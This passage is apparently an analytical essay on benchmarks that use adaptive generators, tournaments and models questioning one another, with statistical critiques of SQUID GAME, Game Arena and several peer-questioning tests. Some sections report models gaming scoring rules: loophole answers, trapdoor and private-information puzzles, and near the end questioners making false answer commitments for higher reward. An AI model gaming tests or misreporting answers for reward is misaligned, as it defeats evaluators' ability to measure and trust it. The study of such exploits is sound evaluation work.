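In 2020, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues introduced PAIRED, a method that rewards a generator for building mazes and similar environments that are hard but solvable. Two agents attempt each environment, a trainee and an ally of the generator. The generator's reward is the ally's score minus the trainee's. That difference is zero for an impossible maze, where both score zero, and for a trivial one, where both get full marks. The generator is rewarded only when the ally succeeds and the trainee fails, and the ally's success proves that the maze can be solved. Once the trainee learns to solve that kind of maze, the generator has to find a harder kind.

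This arrangement can stall if the ally and the trainee become equally good, even if both are still poor at mazes, because the difference between their scores disappears and leaves the generator without a training signal. A generator limited to a small grid will also eventually run out of hard mazes.

R-Zero (Huang et al., 2025) adapts the idea to language models. One model writes maths questions and another answers each question several times. The main part of the question-writer's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. This part peaks at p = ½, the same point at which P(1 − P) peaks. R-Zero has no outside answer key, so it counts the most common answer as correct. That answer is least trustworthy when the answers are split, which is also when the reward is highest.

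Both are training methods, and turning them into tests would take more work. If the generator adapts to each model, each model faces different tasks, and the scores have to be put on a common scale. Peer questioning, in which models write questions for one another, raises similar problems.

### More games or harder games?

The scheduler that Plomecka and colleagues run on Game Arena is also adaptive, but it changes only how many games each pair of models plays, not how hard the games or the opponents are.

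About every four minutes, the scheduler refits the Bradley-Terry ratings for a game. For each pair of models that have played, it takes the gap between their ratings, d, and the standard error of that gap, s. Its confidence about which model is better is

q = Φ(|d| / s)

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution, which turns a number of standard errors into a probability. A gap of zero gives q = 0.5, no better than a coin toss. A gap of 1.645 standard errors gives 0.95. Results against shared opponents also reduce s, so the scheduler can become confident about a pair that has played few direct games.

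Each pair starts with a target of T games in each seating order, where T is 20 for most of the ten games and 100 for poker. If q rises above 0.95, the scheduler multiplies the target by 1 − x³, where x = (q − 0.95)/0.05, and rounds down. With T = 100, the target is still 99 at q = 0.96, drops to 78 at q = 0.98, and falls below 50 only when q reaches about 0.99.

The models played 147,015 games under this rule, 61.7% fewer than the 384,200 they would have played if every scheduled pair had reached its maximum. Running the models cost about $1.44 million, compared with an estimated $3.81 million for the full schedule. The scheduler counted each result in the two team games as four separate results, which made its estimates look certain too early. Plomecka and colleagues estimate that counting each result once would have lowered the 61.7% saving to 58.9%.

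Most of the saving came from lopsided pairs. Pairs at least 500 points apart used 15.5% of their maximum number of games, while pairs within 40 points used 95.6%. With the usual maximum of 40, that is about six games for the lopsided pairs and 38 for the close ones. Six is close to the seven that the earlier calculation gives for a 500-point gap, but 38 is far fewer than the 200 needed for a 40-point gap, so many close pairs remain undecided. Even with all ten games combined, only 11 of the 38 pairs of neighbours on the overall ranking were clearly separated.

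Plomecka and colleagues also tested the rule on an older chess tournament in which 18 models had played all 6,120 possible games. The rule used an average of 1,462 of these games and put 98.9% of the pairs of models in the same order as the full tournament. Spreading the same number of games evenly matched the full tournament's order for 97.9% of pairs. But the top two models were only 6.7 points apart, and the rule put the runner-up first in 77.5% of the trials. A sponsor who wants to name a champion may therefore need to run many more games between those two.

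### Perfect play

Two of Game Arena's ten games, checkers and Four in a Row, are solved, meaning that researchers have proved how each one ends if both sides play perfectly from the start. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2007 that checkers ends in a draw. Allis showed in 1988 that the first player can always win Four in a Row on the standard seven-column, six-row board.

Two perfect checkers players draw every game, and two perfect Four in a Row players who take turns going first each win half their games. In both cases, each player scores 50% and can't do better.

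The P(1 − P) rule doesn't help here because it assumes that every game has a winner. Two perfect checkers players have an expected score of 0.5, which maximizes the formula, but they always draw, so the tester learns nothing new from their games. Game Arena's scheduler counts a draw as half a win and half a loss, so for such a pair it would estimate a gap of zero, set q to 0.5 and keep requesting games until the pair reached its limit.

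Current models are far from this ceiling. Their checkers ratings on Game Arena span 1,375 points. Claude Opus 5 won all four of its checkers games against GPT-5.6 Sol, and eight of their ten games of Four in a Row. Even at the ceiling, games against weaker opponents could separate the best players to some extent. Of two checkers players who never lose, one may set better traps and so win more often against players who make mistakes.

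Difficulty also has a ceiling in games with hidden information. In Kuhn poker, two perfect players break even on average if they take turns going first. Plomecka and colleagues list two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes as essentially solved. Game Arena uses the no-limit version, which nobody has solved, although specialised programs already play it better than people.

A game can also stop separating strong players long before anyone solves it. The best chess engines draw so often from the normal starting position that organisers of engine championships make them start from unbalanced openings, with each engine playing both sides. This restores decisive games, but someone has to choose openings unbalanced enough to produce wins and not so unbalanced that the same side always wins.

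### Weak pools

An unsolved game can still be an easy test if the opponents are weak. In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow had 19 systems, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, play StarCraft: Brood War directly, without writing a bot first. Each pair met once, for 171 matches in total. OpenAI's Astra model, at one of its higher reasoning settings, won all 18 of its matches, yet Swerdlow judged that none of the models played beyond a beginner's level. Some older models played the real-time game as if it were turn-based and lost their bases while thinking.

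A perfect record also doesn't show how strong the winner is. With 18 wins in 18 matches, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from about 81% to 100%. The plain Bradley-Terry model cannot give such a player a finite rating, because a higher rating always makes the results more probable. Game Arena's scheduler gets a finite rating by penalizing extreme ones, but the winner's rating lead then depends partly on the size of the penalty.

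Astra beat every rival in Swerdlow's matches but won 7% of its games against the best bots in StarSkirmish. One task involves playing live and the other writing a program, so the results don't measure the same skill. Still, a reader who saw only Swerdlow's win rate could easily mistake a good beginner for an expert.

The same thing happens to a lesser degree in a large pool. In chess on Game Arena, Gemini 4 Carbon is rated 817 points above GPT-5.2, the model in the middle of the ranking, and its expected score against GPT-5.2 is about 99%. A game between them gives about 1/28 as much information as an even game. Even Carbon's closest chess rival, Gemini 3.8 Flash, has an expected score of only about 25% against it. A copy of Carbon would always be an even match for it, but the result would not show how Carbon compares with any other model.

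Whether a pool of opponents is weak also depends on the game. Carbon leads the overall ranking but comes last of the 39 models in Dots and Boxes, a pencil-and-paper game in which players draw lines to complete squares. It used more than twice as many tokens per turn there as any other model, so a limit on time or output may have caused some of its losses. Its rating there implies that it would lose to Claude Fable 5.2 more than 99% of the time, yet no other model in the pool matches it at chess.

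## What happened when one benchmark combined both methods?

SQUID GAME, the tournament that Chen and colleagues call "never-saturating", uses both hidden information and live opponents. They entered 52 language models, the newest from August 2025, and ran the tournament 20 times. Each run starts with all 52 models, and only those that survive a level go on to the next. Throughout the run, the models receive broadcasts about the state of the tournament.

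The last column of the table gives the share of the models entering a level that survived it.

| Level | What the model does | What is hidden | Opponent | Survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Red-Green Light | Answers questions and handles random interruptions | When the next interruption will come | None | 35.1% |
| 2. Sugar Honeycombs | Simplifies a needlessly complicated program | The clean original | None | 65.8% |
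| 3. Tug of War | Debates in a team of three | The other team's next arguments | Another team | 80.2% |
| 4. Marbles | Writes questions for another model and answers its questions | The questioner's own answer | One model | 91.3% |
| 5. Glass Stepping Stones | Crosses a bridge by choosing left or right 20 times | The safe route | None | 41.8% |
| 6. The Final | Tries to talk another model into an unsafe answer, and resists the same | The attacker's aim | One model | 27.1% |

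Only three of the six levels have a model that tries to make another model fail, and together they eliminated about six models on average. The first level eliminated an average of 33.75, the second about six and the bridge about five. Nearly nine in ten eliminations therefore did not depend on an opponent's strength.

### The levels without an opponent

In Red-Green Light, the model answers questions from LiveBench, a public benchmark, for up to 20 steps. Each step has a 40% chance of an interruption. The model must then stop, add up the digits in a five-character string, and reply with that string followed by five new digits that have the same sum. A single mistake eliminates it. A full run has about eight interruptions, so a model that handles each one correctly 90% of the time survives all eight about 43% of the time.

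The results were close to all or nothing, with seven models passing all 20 tournaments and 17 passing none. Claude Opus 4 passed every time with extended thinking and failed every time without it. OpenAI's o3 passed nine of the 20, while the smaller o3-mini passed all 20. Reasoning before answering doesn't fully explain the results, since the reasoning version of Grok 3 failed all 20 times. Chen and colleagues blame many of the failures on poor arithmetic. Strict formatting may also have contributed, because the model had to output the code "and nothing else".

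The 17 models that never passed, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4.1, did not face an opponent, so SQUID GAME did not measure how they debate, question or defend.

Some weaker models, from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V3 families, succeeded by reordering the digits they had received. Given 40713, for example, a model can reply with 31704, which has the same sum. The printed prompt allows this, since it asks only for a new five-digit string with the right sum. Chen and colleagues call it a loophole and suggest that models may have picked up such shortcuts from the style of existing benchmarks, but a model doesn't need exposure to benchmarks to find the easiest correct answer.

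For Sugar Honeycombs, Chen and colleagues took working programs from two public coding benchmarks, HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, and had a language model make them convoluted without changing what they do. The contestant has to return a concise version that passes five tests. Chen and colleagues describe this level as static evaluation. The strongest models almost always passed, with o3-mini succeeding all 20 times and Gemini 2.5 Pro 19 times.

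### Matches that nobody loses

Tug of War puts two teams of three models on opposite sides of a question from the 2025 world universities debating championship. In each team, one model leads, one supplies evidence and one sums up. Each team has a quota of characters for its speeches and loses at once if it runs out. Five matches ended this way. DeepSeek-R1 was involved in three of them, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 with thinking accounted for the other two. The quota therefore tests whether a model can be brief, and a stronger opponent doesn't make brevity much harder.

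A judge then reads a team's final summary and decides whether it upholds, weakens or contradicts the team's original position. A team can pass this test while losing the argument. If every debate had eliminated one of its two teams, about half of the debaters would have survived, but 80.2% did.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the judge and a contestant, and it survived the level all 19 times it got there. Chen and colleagues also had five people judge the summaries, and the model agreed with them more than 95% of the time. This eases the concern about favouritism only somewhat, because it is usually obvious whether a summary has reversed its position, as Chen and colleagues note. Most teams also survived, so a judge that always answered "uphold" would probably have agreed with people most of the time.

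Of the levels, Marbles depends most directly on the opponent. Two models start with ten chips each. One writes a question and supplies the answer, and the other replies. The questioner gains a chip if the reply is wrong and loses one if it is correct. Each model sees both scores and its opponent's name, so it can ask questions that target that model's known weaknesses. The game ends when one model runs out of chips or after 20 rounds.

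On average, this level eliminated fewer than one model per tournament from a field of almost ten, even though it is where difficulty should be most likely to rise with the opponent. Twelve of the 23 models that reached it passed every time. Nearly all the models were better at answering questions than at asking them, and most of their questions tested general knowledge. When both sides take turns asking and answer everything correctly, the chips go back and forth, and each side finishes with the ten it started with.

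This is saturation in an adversarial test. Chen and colleagues attribute it to questions that models write without guidance, which do little to challenge the top models. The test could saturate without perfect play because the models only had to be better at answering questions than at writing hard ones. To keep games from saturating, *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) recommends ones in which the players' interests only partly conflict, because these tend to have many equilibria (combinations of strategies where no player gains by being the only one to switch) with very different payoffs.

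Other contests have also favoured the defender. In *AREG*, by Sakhawat, Anonta and Fahim, models tried to get money out of one another through negotiation, and the side that resisted had a systematic advantage. If defence is generally easier, improving both sides equally may produce more stalemates.

The marbles scoring can also reward a questioner for being wrong. The judge compares each reply with the questioner's own answer, and the printed prompt doesn't include an instruction to check whether that answer is true. If it's false, the judge may reject a correct reply, and the questioner can win a chip.

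### Crossing the bridge

On the glass bridge, each of the 20 steps has a safe panel and a trap. The models go one at a time, and each sees every earlier choice and where the previous models fell. The first model has no information, so its chance of crossing is one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

A model that follows the record correctly can still fall by guessing wrong at the first unknown step. Some model has to guess first at each of the 20 steps, and half of these guesses are wrong, so on average ten models fall before the whole route is known, even if they all read the record perfectly. The average field was about nine models. Survival therefore depended heavily on how many models entered and which one went last. A larger field also makes the level easier for the models at the back, which is the opposite of opponent-scaled difficulty.

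Chen and colleagues also counted how often each model failed to follow the route already shown in the record, which is a better measure of skill. GPT-5 made no such errors in 13 appearances. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 made six errors in five appearances, and Claude Opus 4 with thinking made six in 13.

### Why the final's 27.1% is not a measure of difficulty

The final has one survivor by design. An average of 3.69 models entered it, so the survival rate was 1/3.69, or 27.1%, regardless of how persuasive the finalists were. The rate would be 50% with two finalists and 12.5% with eight, so a low rate shows only that several models reached the last level.

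The study's other tables raise a further problem. They list each model's pass rate at every level and how often it reached the bridge. Multiplying these figures gives 48 places in the final across the 20 knock-out tournaments but only seven wins, when there should have been 20. Gemini 2.5 Pro had three of the wins, GPT-5 had two, and o3-mini and ByteDance's Seed 1.6 had one each.

The average of 3.69 matches 48 places in 13 finals, so seven tournaments seem to have ended without a final, probably because nobody crossed the bridge or too few models were left. Six of the 13 finals still have no recorded winner.

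The missing finals also affect the bridge's survival rate. The reported 41.8% is the average number of finalists (3.69) divided by the average number of models that entered the level (8.83). The average for finalists apparently leaves out tournaments that had none, while the average for entrants includes some of those tournaments. Pooling all the attempts in the per-model tables gives a survival rate of about 30%.

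Seven wins are also far too few to rank the finalists. Gemini 2.5 Pro won three of its eight finals and GPT-5 won two of its six, a difference that luck could easily produce.

### What changed when the levels changed places

Chen and colleagues also ran the levels in different orders, and survival changed sharply, falling to 0% in one case. Each level tests only the models that survived the earlier ones, so its survival rate depends on its place in the sequence as well as its difficulty. The 91.3% survival rate for marbles, for example, comes from a small group of models that had already survived interruptions, code repair and a debate.

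The same filtering makes the scores of individual models hard to compare. Qwen2.5-72B reached the second level in one of 20 tournaments and passed it, so its pass rate there is 100%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the second level in all 20 and passed it in 19, a pass rate of 95%.

Chen and colleagues then average each model's pass rates over the six levels, weighting each level equally. Gemini 1.5 Flash reached the second level, code repair, seven times and passed once. That time it also passed the debate and marbles levels, so its pass rate on each of those was 100%. Its average is 0.416, well above the 0.296 of the newer and much larger Qwen3-235B. If Gemini 1.5 Flash had failed that one code repair, its average would have been 0.058.

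A round-robin avoids this filtering because everyone plays everyone. *The efficacy of tournament designs* (2021), a study of contests between 32 players, found that round-robins outperform knock-outs.

*Agent Island* (2026), a later benchmark built on multiplayer games, handles different fields of players with a rating model called Plackett-Luce, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two competitors. A player's chance of finishing first is its strength divided by the total strength of everyone in the game, and the model applies the same rule to each remaining place among the players left. Beating a strong field therefore counts for more than beating a weak one, whereas the two count the same in SQUID GAME's averages.

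### Does it stay hard?

"Never-saturating" is a claim about future models, so testing it requires rerunning the tournament as new ones are released. The February 2026 revision still includes no model newer than August 2025, and no published run has tested later models on SQUID GAME. There also appears to be no independent replication. According to the paper, the code and data will be released in the future, so an exact replication will be difficult until then.

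Unlike SQUID GAME, which reports results from a single point in time, Game Arena keeps a running record. Plomecka and colleagues keep adding new models, so their results can show whether the gaps between the top models are growing or shrinking.

Chen and colleagues found that newer models within a family did much better than older ones, and the reasoning model Qwen3-8B beat the nine times larger Qwen2.5-72B. Ten of the 52 models passed the first level, Red-Green Light, at least 95% of the time. As more models reach that rate, the level will stop separating the strong ones unless somebody makes it harder. The same applies to the code repairs, since neither level has opponents that get stronger as models improve.

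In the final, a stronger attacker could make the defender's job harder, but only if attack improves at least as fast as defence. Marbles gives some reason to doubt that it does.

### The case for fresh interaction

Chen and colleagues base their argument partly on survival rates, but they also built SQUID GAME to resist memorisation. Knowing the safe route across one bridge doesn't help a model cross the next, and it can't study marbles questions that its opponent hasn't yet written.

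This argument works well for the marbles and bridge levels, which use no outside data, but it is weaker for the rest. The debating questions are public, the first two levels draw on public benchmarks, and the final takes its safety questions from another benchmark, SALAD-Bench.

Chen and colleagues change the coding problems before using them, but their instructions for making a program convoluted require its function name to stay the same. A model that has memorised HumanEval, which dates from 2021, could use the name to reproduce the original short solution. That solution would do very well, because the model is told to write a program that is as concise as possible.

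SQUID GAME probably resists memorisation better than a plain list of the same questions, because an interruption or an opponent's speech makes a rehearsed answer less useful even when the material is public. Chen and colleagues didn't compare old problems with new ones at the same level, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

### A correlation of 0.3675

Chen and colleagues also argue that SQUID GAME measures something ordinary benchmarks miss. They found a correlation of 0.3675 between the sum of each model's pass rates across the six levels and its score on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Correlations were also low between Red-Green Light and LiveBench's instruction-following scores, and between the code repairs and LiveCodeBench. They suggest that static and dynamic abilities "may represent two largely orthogonal dimensions".

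Two of these three comparisons involve levels that have no opponent and use questions from the benchmarks they are compared with. A low correlation in these two may show that interruptions or untidy code change which models do well, but it can't show that facing an opponent takes a separate ability.

The Chatbot Arena figure is also imprecise. Even if all 52 models counted towards it, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1, which is close to no relationship, to about 0.6, which is a fairly strong one.

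Noise pulls a correlation towards zero, too. Charles Spearman published a formula for this effect in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between models rather than chance. Suppose Chatbot Arena were perfectly reliable. If SQUID GAME totals had a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation of 0.3675 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.52. For the true correlation to be 0.8, SQUID GAME's reliability would have to be as low as 0.21.

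Luck on that scale seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. Gemini 1.5 Flash's total depends on one good run, but many models failed or passed the first level very consistently. Chen and colleagues could measure how reliable the totals are by splitting their existing 20 tournaments into two sets of ten and checking how well the totals agree.

The first level probably affects the totals more than luck does. It leaves 17 models with a total of zero, so GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Opus 4.1 tie for last place, although people voting on their answers would be unlikely to rate them as equals. The totals for those models therefore mostly reflect one task, adding up digits after an interruption, rather than how they behave against an opponent. A rerun would mostly reproduce those zeros, so the score can be repeatable without measuring what its designers wanted.

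A real difference in ability remains possible. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that two benchmarks for the same concept may correlate weakly because one of them is invalid, or because they measure different but equally valid versions of it. They also found that a shared scoring format predicted correlations between benchmarks better than a shared concept did. SQUID GAME's format differs greatly from Chatbot Arena's, and that difference alone could lower the correlation between them.

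Showing that SQUID GAME measures a new ability would require a second test of that ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that different measures of one ability should share a signal that is separate from each measure's own errors. If SQUID GAME measures skill against opponents, models that do well in its debates and its final should also do better in other adversarial games than their scores on static benchmarks would predict. Chen and colleagues compared SQUID GAME only with LiveBench, LiveCodeBench and Chatbot Arena, none of which has a model play against an opponent that is trying to make it fail.

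## Can models keep tests hard by writing questions for each other?

If better models write harder questions, a test in which models question each other should get harder each time a better model joins. In SQUID GAME's marbles level, most of the questions were too easy for that to happen. Five other projects have built whole tests around models questioning each other, with more success.

The idea is old. In 1535, the Venetian mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia and his rival Antonio Maria Fior each set the other thirty problems. Fior expected to win because all his problems required an unpublished formula for one type of cubic equation, which his teacher, Scipione del Ferro, had told him. But Tartaglia worked out the formula himself and solved all thirty, while Fior solved none of Tartaglia's.

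### Winning with a secret

A model can do what Fior tried to do, even without a formula. It can beat any opponent by asking "What number am I thinking of?" *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* (Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues, 2026) calls this a private-information attack. Making the questioner write down the number in advance stops it from changing its answer, but the question still doesn't test any ability.

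Other secrets are harder to spot because the question looks like ordinary mathematics. Suppose the questioner multiplies two prime numbers and asks for the factors of the product. If the primes are 89 and 97, the product is 8,633, and a solver can find the factors by trying small primes in turn. If the primes have 300 digits each, a computer can still multiply them instantly, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover them in a practical amount of time. Cryptographers use the word "trapdoor" for a problem that is easy in one direction and very hard in the other, except for someone who knows the secret.

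The factoring question has one right answer, and anyone can check it by multiplying, so a rule that questions must be clear and verifiable doesn't exclude it. But a weak model with a calculator could use it to beat a much stronger one, and could make it harder just by adding digits, so its difficulty would have nothing to do with either model's ability.

### Predicting what a program prints

In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025) have models write short programs and predict what each other's programs print. The researchers run each program to get the right answer, so they don't need a judge or have to trust the questioner. This design avoids most secrets because every solver sees the whole program, including any number the questioner might have wanted to hide.

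A game lasts 50 rounds. In each round, every model sets one question for all the others and has to answer it too. The questions are multiple choice, and the questioner supplies nine wrong answers for each. A solver sees the right answer and three of the wrong ones in random order, then answers the same question again with different sets of options until the estimate of its success rate is stable. A question is rejected if it is too similar to the questioner's earlier ones, so a model can't keep using the same trick.

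Gould and colleagues tested six models and found that questions written by weaker models could reliably distinguish between stronger ones. This works because writing a program is often easier than predicting its output. A weak model can write a loop whose output it can't predict, and running the loop gives the correct answer. The stronger models then differ in how often they get it right.

They also found that models could write questions that favoured their own abilities but were not very good at targeting opponents. In a comparison of four models, showing the questioners more of the game's history hardly changed the rankings, though it led some to adjust the difficulty of their questions.

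This approach limits the range of questions. A program can solve a chess position or a sum, but it can't determine whether a legal argument is sound. A question can also be hard only because the program runs through many tedious steps, in which case the question tests carefulness more than insight.

### Working backwards

*The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) also uses programs, but the solver has to work backwards. The questioner writes a Python function that returns true or false, and the solver has to find an input that makes it return true. The questioner must also supply a working input, and the solver gets a point if that input fails. The questioner gets a point if its own input works and the solver's doesn't. If both inputs work, nobody scores.

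Eighteen models played 918 duels of 14 rounds each, at a total cost of about $2,400. Writing a good puzzle was much harder than solving one. Questioners failed to score in 83.7% of rounds. The opponent solved the puzzle in 55.6% of rounds, and the questioner's own solution was wrong in 28.2%. GPT-5.4 was the exception, scoring in 60.4% of its rounds as questioner, followed by GPT-5.5 with 38.2%.

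A trapdoor makes it hard to work backwards, and the best questioners used this. About half of GPT-5.5's puzzles involved cryptography. Nearly half of GPT-5.4's involved hashing, which scrambles data in a way that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Henniger and Poesia also had three models, one of them a contestant, try all the valid puzzles outside the duels. Those models solved 45% of the cryptography puzzles and 94% of those about manipulating digits. In one of its winning puzzles, GPT-5.4 hid a factoring problem in six lines of code, with a 39-digit prime as the answer.

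The models apparently had to do all the arithmetic themselves, which limited this tactic. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote a five-line encryption puzzle and lost the round because it got its own solution wrong. In another of its puzzles, the intended answer was 233,341,700,023, but GPT-5.5 found that 1 also worked. A questioner that could run code would make fewer of these mistakes and could reliably produce practically unsolvable puzzles.

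To get some idea of how much secrets mattered, Henniger and Poesia asked each model to solve its own puzzles without its notes. A model that had multiplied two primes in its notes would then have to factor the product. For 95% of the valid puzzles, either the opponent or the questioner without its notes found a solution. They consider the remaining 5% genuinely difficult.

That 5% makes up a much larger share of the puzzles that won points. GPT-5.4 won points with 431 puzzles but could not solve 99 of them (23%) without its notes. The share across all the models was also about 23%. The table shows how often the leading questioners would have scored if a puzzle had counted only when the model that wrote it could solve it again.

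| Questioner | Rounds won as scored | Rounds won if the author must solve it again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.4% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.2% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8% | 27.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.7% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18.6% | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16.9% | 13.0% |

The top four stay in the same order, but GPT-5.4's lead over GPT-5.5 halves. Some of the 99 puzzles didn't rely on a secret, since each model had only one more try and may have failed a fair puzzle by chance. The rule would still be an easy improvement, because it removes most of the benefit of knowing something that can't be worked out.

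### Mathematics duels

In *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 19 models each wrote 30 mathematics problems and solved the other models' problems. Each answer had to be a single mathematical expression, which software compared with the problem-writer's answer. If any solver's answer differed, GPT-5.4 checked whether the problem had one well-defined solution and decided which answer was right. It threw out 11 of the 570 problems.

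GPT-5.4 was also a contestant, and the best solver. Xu and colleagues repeated the checks on 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with GPT-5.4 on whether to keep or exclude a problem 97.5% of the time. This reduces the concern about favouritism, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was the other leading contestant, and their agreement can't rule out shared mistakes.

Xu and colleagues estimate model ability and problem difficulty together, using a simple form of the item-response model from adaptive testing. A model's rating as an author is the average difficulty of its problems. If a model answers its own problem wrong, its credit for that problem can't exceed the average for the problems it got right. This keeps a model from earning a high rating with problems it only thought it could solve.

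The rule doesn't prevent trapdoors, since an author who hides two prime factors knows the right answer. The ban on tools probably helps more. In a separate test with four strong authors, letting solvers run code cut their error rate only from 25.0% to 21.1%, so most of the difficulty did not come from heavy calculation.

The best solver and the best author were different models. GPT-5.4 had the highest rating as a solver, but solvers found Gemini 3.1 Pro's problems the hardest, getting 62.9% of them right on average. With the two roles weighted equally, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first overall.

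### A panel that vets each question

*LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different team than SQUID GAME, allows questions that no program can check. The questioner submits a question, a reference answer and a procedure for verifying that answer. Three models that are not playing judge the submission, and the question is used only if all of them accept it. The opponent sees only the question, and a majority of the judges decides whether its reply matches the reference answer.

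Ten models played in every pairing, for 3,600 rounds in total. The questioner always sees how its opponent did in the earlier rounds of the match, so it can look for weaknesses and return to them. Questions come from six domains, including natural science, code and logic.

An answerer gets one point for a correct reply. A questioner gets one point when the answerer fails an accepted question and loses one when the panel rejects its question. To discourage a questioner from using the same weakness repeatedly, the third success in a domain earns half a point and each later success earns 0.2. This discount doesn't apply in the last two of the ten rounds.

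GPT-5.5 was the best in both roles. It answered 98.6% of the accepted questions correctly and exposed a failure in 23.1% of its rounds as questioner. Among lower-ranked models, doing well in one role did not reliably mean doing well in the other.

| Model | Exposed a failure | Question rejected | Answered correctly | Overall rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.1% | 9.7% | 98.6% | 1 |
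| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0% | 8.1% | 97.4% | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5.3% | 13.1% | 97.6% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 91.3% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.6% | 17.8% | 84.7% | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.7% | 22.2% | 66.6% | 9 |

Claude Opus 4.6 came last as a questioner because the panel rejected 30.0% of its questions. When Chen and colleagues read rejected questions from all the models, they found calculations that contradicted the stated answer and code whose output depended on an unspecified version of the language. Sometimes a model found a flaw while checking its work and corrected its reasoning but not the question.

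Only three of the ten models had a positive average score as questioners. The other seven would have scored higher in that role by always asking trivial questions, which score zero.

The scoring also explains how Claude Opus 4.6 could be the worst questioner and still come sixth overall. The model with more points after both have taken each role wins the game. A questioner loses a point if its question is rejected, and its opponent gains a point for a correct reply, so either outcome puts the questioner one point further behind. A rejected question is therefore no worse for its chances of winning than an easy one. A model wins by exposing more failures than its opponent does, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost relatively few points by failing questions itself.

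### Do the weaknesses last?

A wrong answer might reflect one odd question, so Chen and colleagues checked whether models failed again in the same domains. They had each pair of models play four games, using the first two to find domains where a model failed and the last two to test it on new questions in those domains. With the same questioner, models failed 31.4% of the time in domains where they had failed before and 7.1% of the time in domains where they had not. With a different questioner, the rates were 18.3% and 3.6%.

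The second comparison is more convincing because it shows that the weakness doesn't come only from one questioner's style. But some of the gap probably comes from overall differences between the models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered only about two-thirds of their questions correctly, so they had earlier failures in more domains than GPT-5.5 did, and would fail again more often even if each were equally weak in every domain. Both also ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and some of their weaknesses might disappear with a different setting.

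Questioners used what they had learned. After a failure, 20.2% of the next questions were in the same domain, compared with 4.0% after a correct answer. The prompt's instructions to look for weaknesses and follow up on them don't seem to be the reason. Without the explicit advice on attacking weaknesses, questioners stayed in the same domain after a failure more often, and the ranking of the models barely changed.

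### What a panel misses

The panel would reject "What number am I thinking of?" because the judges couldn't verify the answer. It might well accept a question that asks for the two prime factors of a large number, because the questioner would list the primes in the verification procedure, the judges could multiply them to check, and the printed instructions don't prohibit problems that are easy to check but impractical to solve.

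The panel can also make mistakes, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not systematically checked its decisions with experts or software. Judges are told to reject a question when in doubt, so some of the rejected questions may have been sound but too hard for a judge to follow.

The judges could limit how difficult the questions get, since each one has a veto. In a later tournament with 18 models, the three original judges also played. GLM-5.2 came 6th, Kimi K2.6 came 7th and MiniMax M2.7 came 15th. A question in the original tournament had to satisfy MiniMax M2.7 before GPT-5.5 could see it. Checking a worked solution is easier than finding one, so MiniMax M2.7 can approve some questions it couldn't solve itself, but the limit on difficulty doesn't rise when better players join.

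### Rewarding disagreement

Han and colleagues do without a judge altogether. In their protocol, SepaRank, a questioner writes a yes-or-no question and privately commits to an answer. A group of solvers each report the probability that the committed answer is yes. The questioner's reward depends only on how much those probabilities differ:

reward = 4 × variance of the reported probabilities

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. It can't exceed 0.25 for numbers between 0 and 1, so the reward runs from 0 to 1.

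Suppose the question is "Am I thinking of an even number?" A solver with no information should say 0.5. If every solver does, the variance of their answers is zero and the questioner earns nothing. A trapdoor question, such as whether the second digit of a huge number's smaller prime factor is odd, also earns little or nothing if nobody can work it out, because sensible solvers will all give roughly the same probability.

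Now suppose two solvers can work out the answer to a question and two are misled. They report 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and each report is 0.4 away from it, so the variance is 0.4², or 0.16, and the reward is 0.64. The questioner does well by asking about something that some models understand and others don't.

Solvers lose points equal to the squared difference between their probability and the committed answer, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. This gives them a reason to be honest about what they don't know. When the answer is a coin toss, a solver that says 0.5 always loses 0.25, while one that says 0.9 loses 0.01 half the time and 0.81 the other half, for an average of 0.41.

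The protection against secrets therefore depends on the solvers being calibrated, so that things they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. If four overconfident solvers each guess 0.9 or 0.1 at random on the even-number question, the average variance is 0.12 and the questioner earns 0.48 for a question that tests nothing. Some real models behave rather like this, including GPT-4o mini, which was confident but on the wrong side 40% of the time. Its average loss was 0.388, worse than if it had answered 0.5 to everything.

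### Why dishonest questioners earned more

Han and colleagues tried the protocol on 11 models, in ten games of 20 rounds, with five solvers for each question. To save money, they ran the models with little or no reasoning. In one version the questions were in plain English. In the other, the questioner wrote a program that returned 0 or 1 and committed to one of those values.

The questioner could commit to a value that the program didn't return, and the solvers' losses depended on the commitment. About 87% of commitments were true, but the false ones earned the questioner 2.4 times as much. GPT-5.5 came first overall and made false commitments most often, about 41% of the time.

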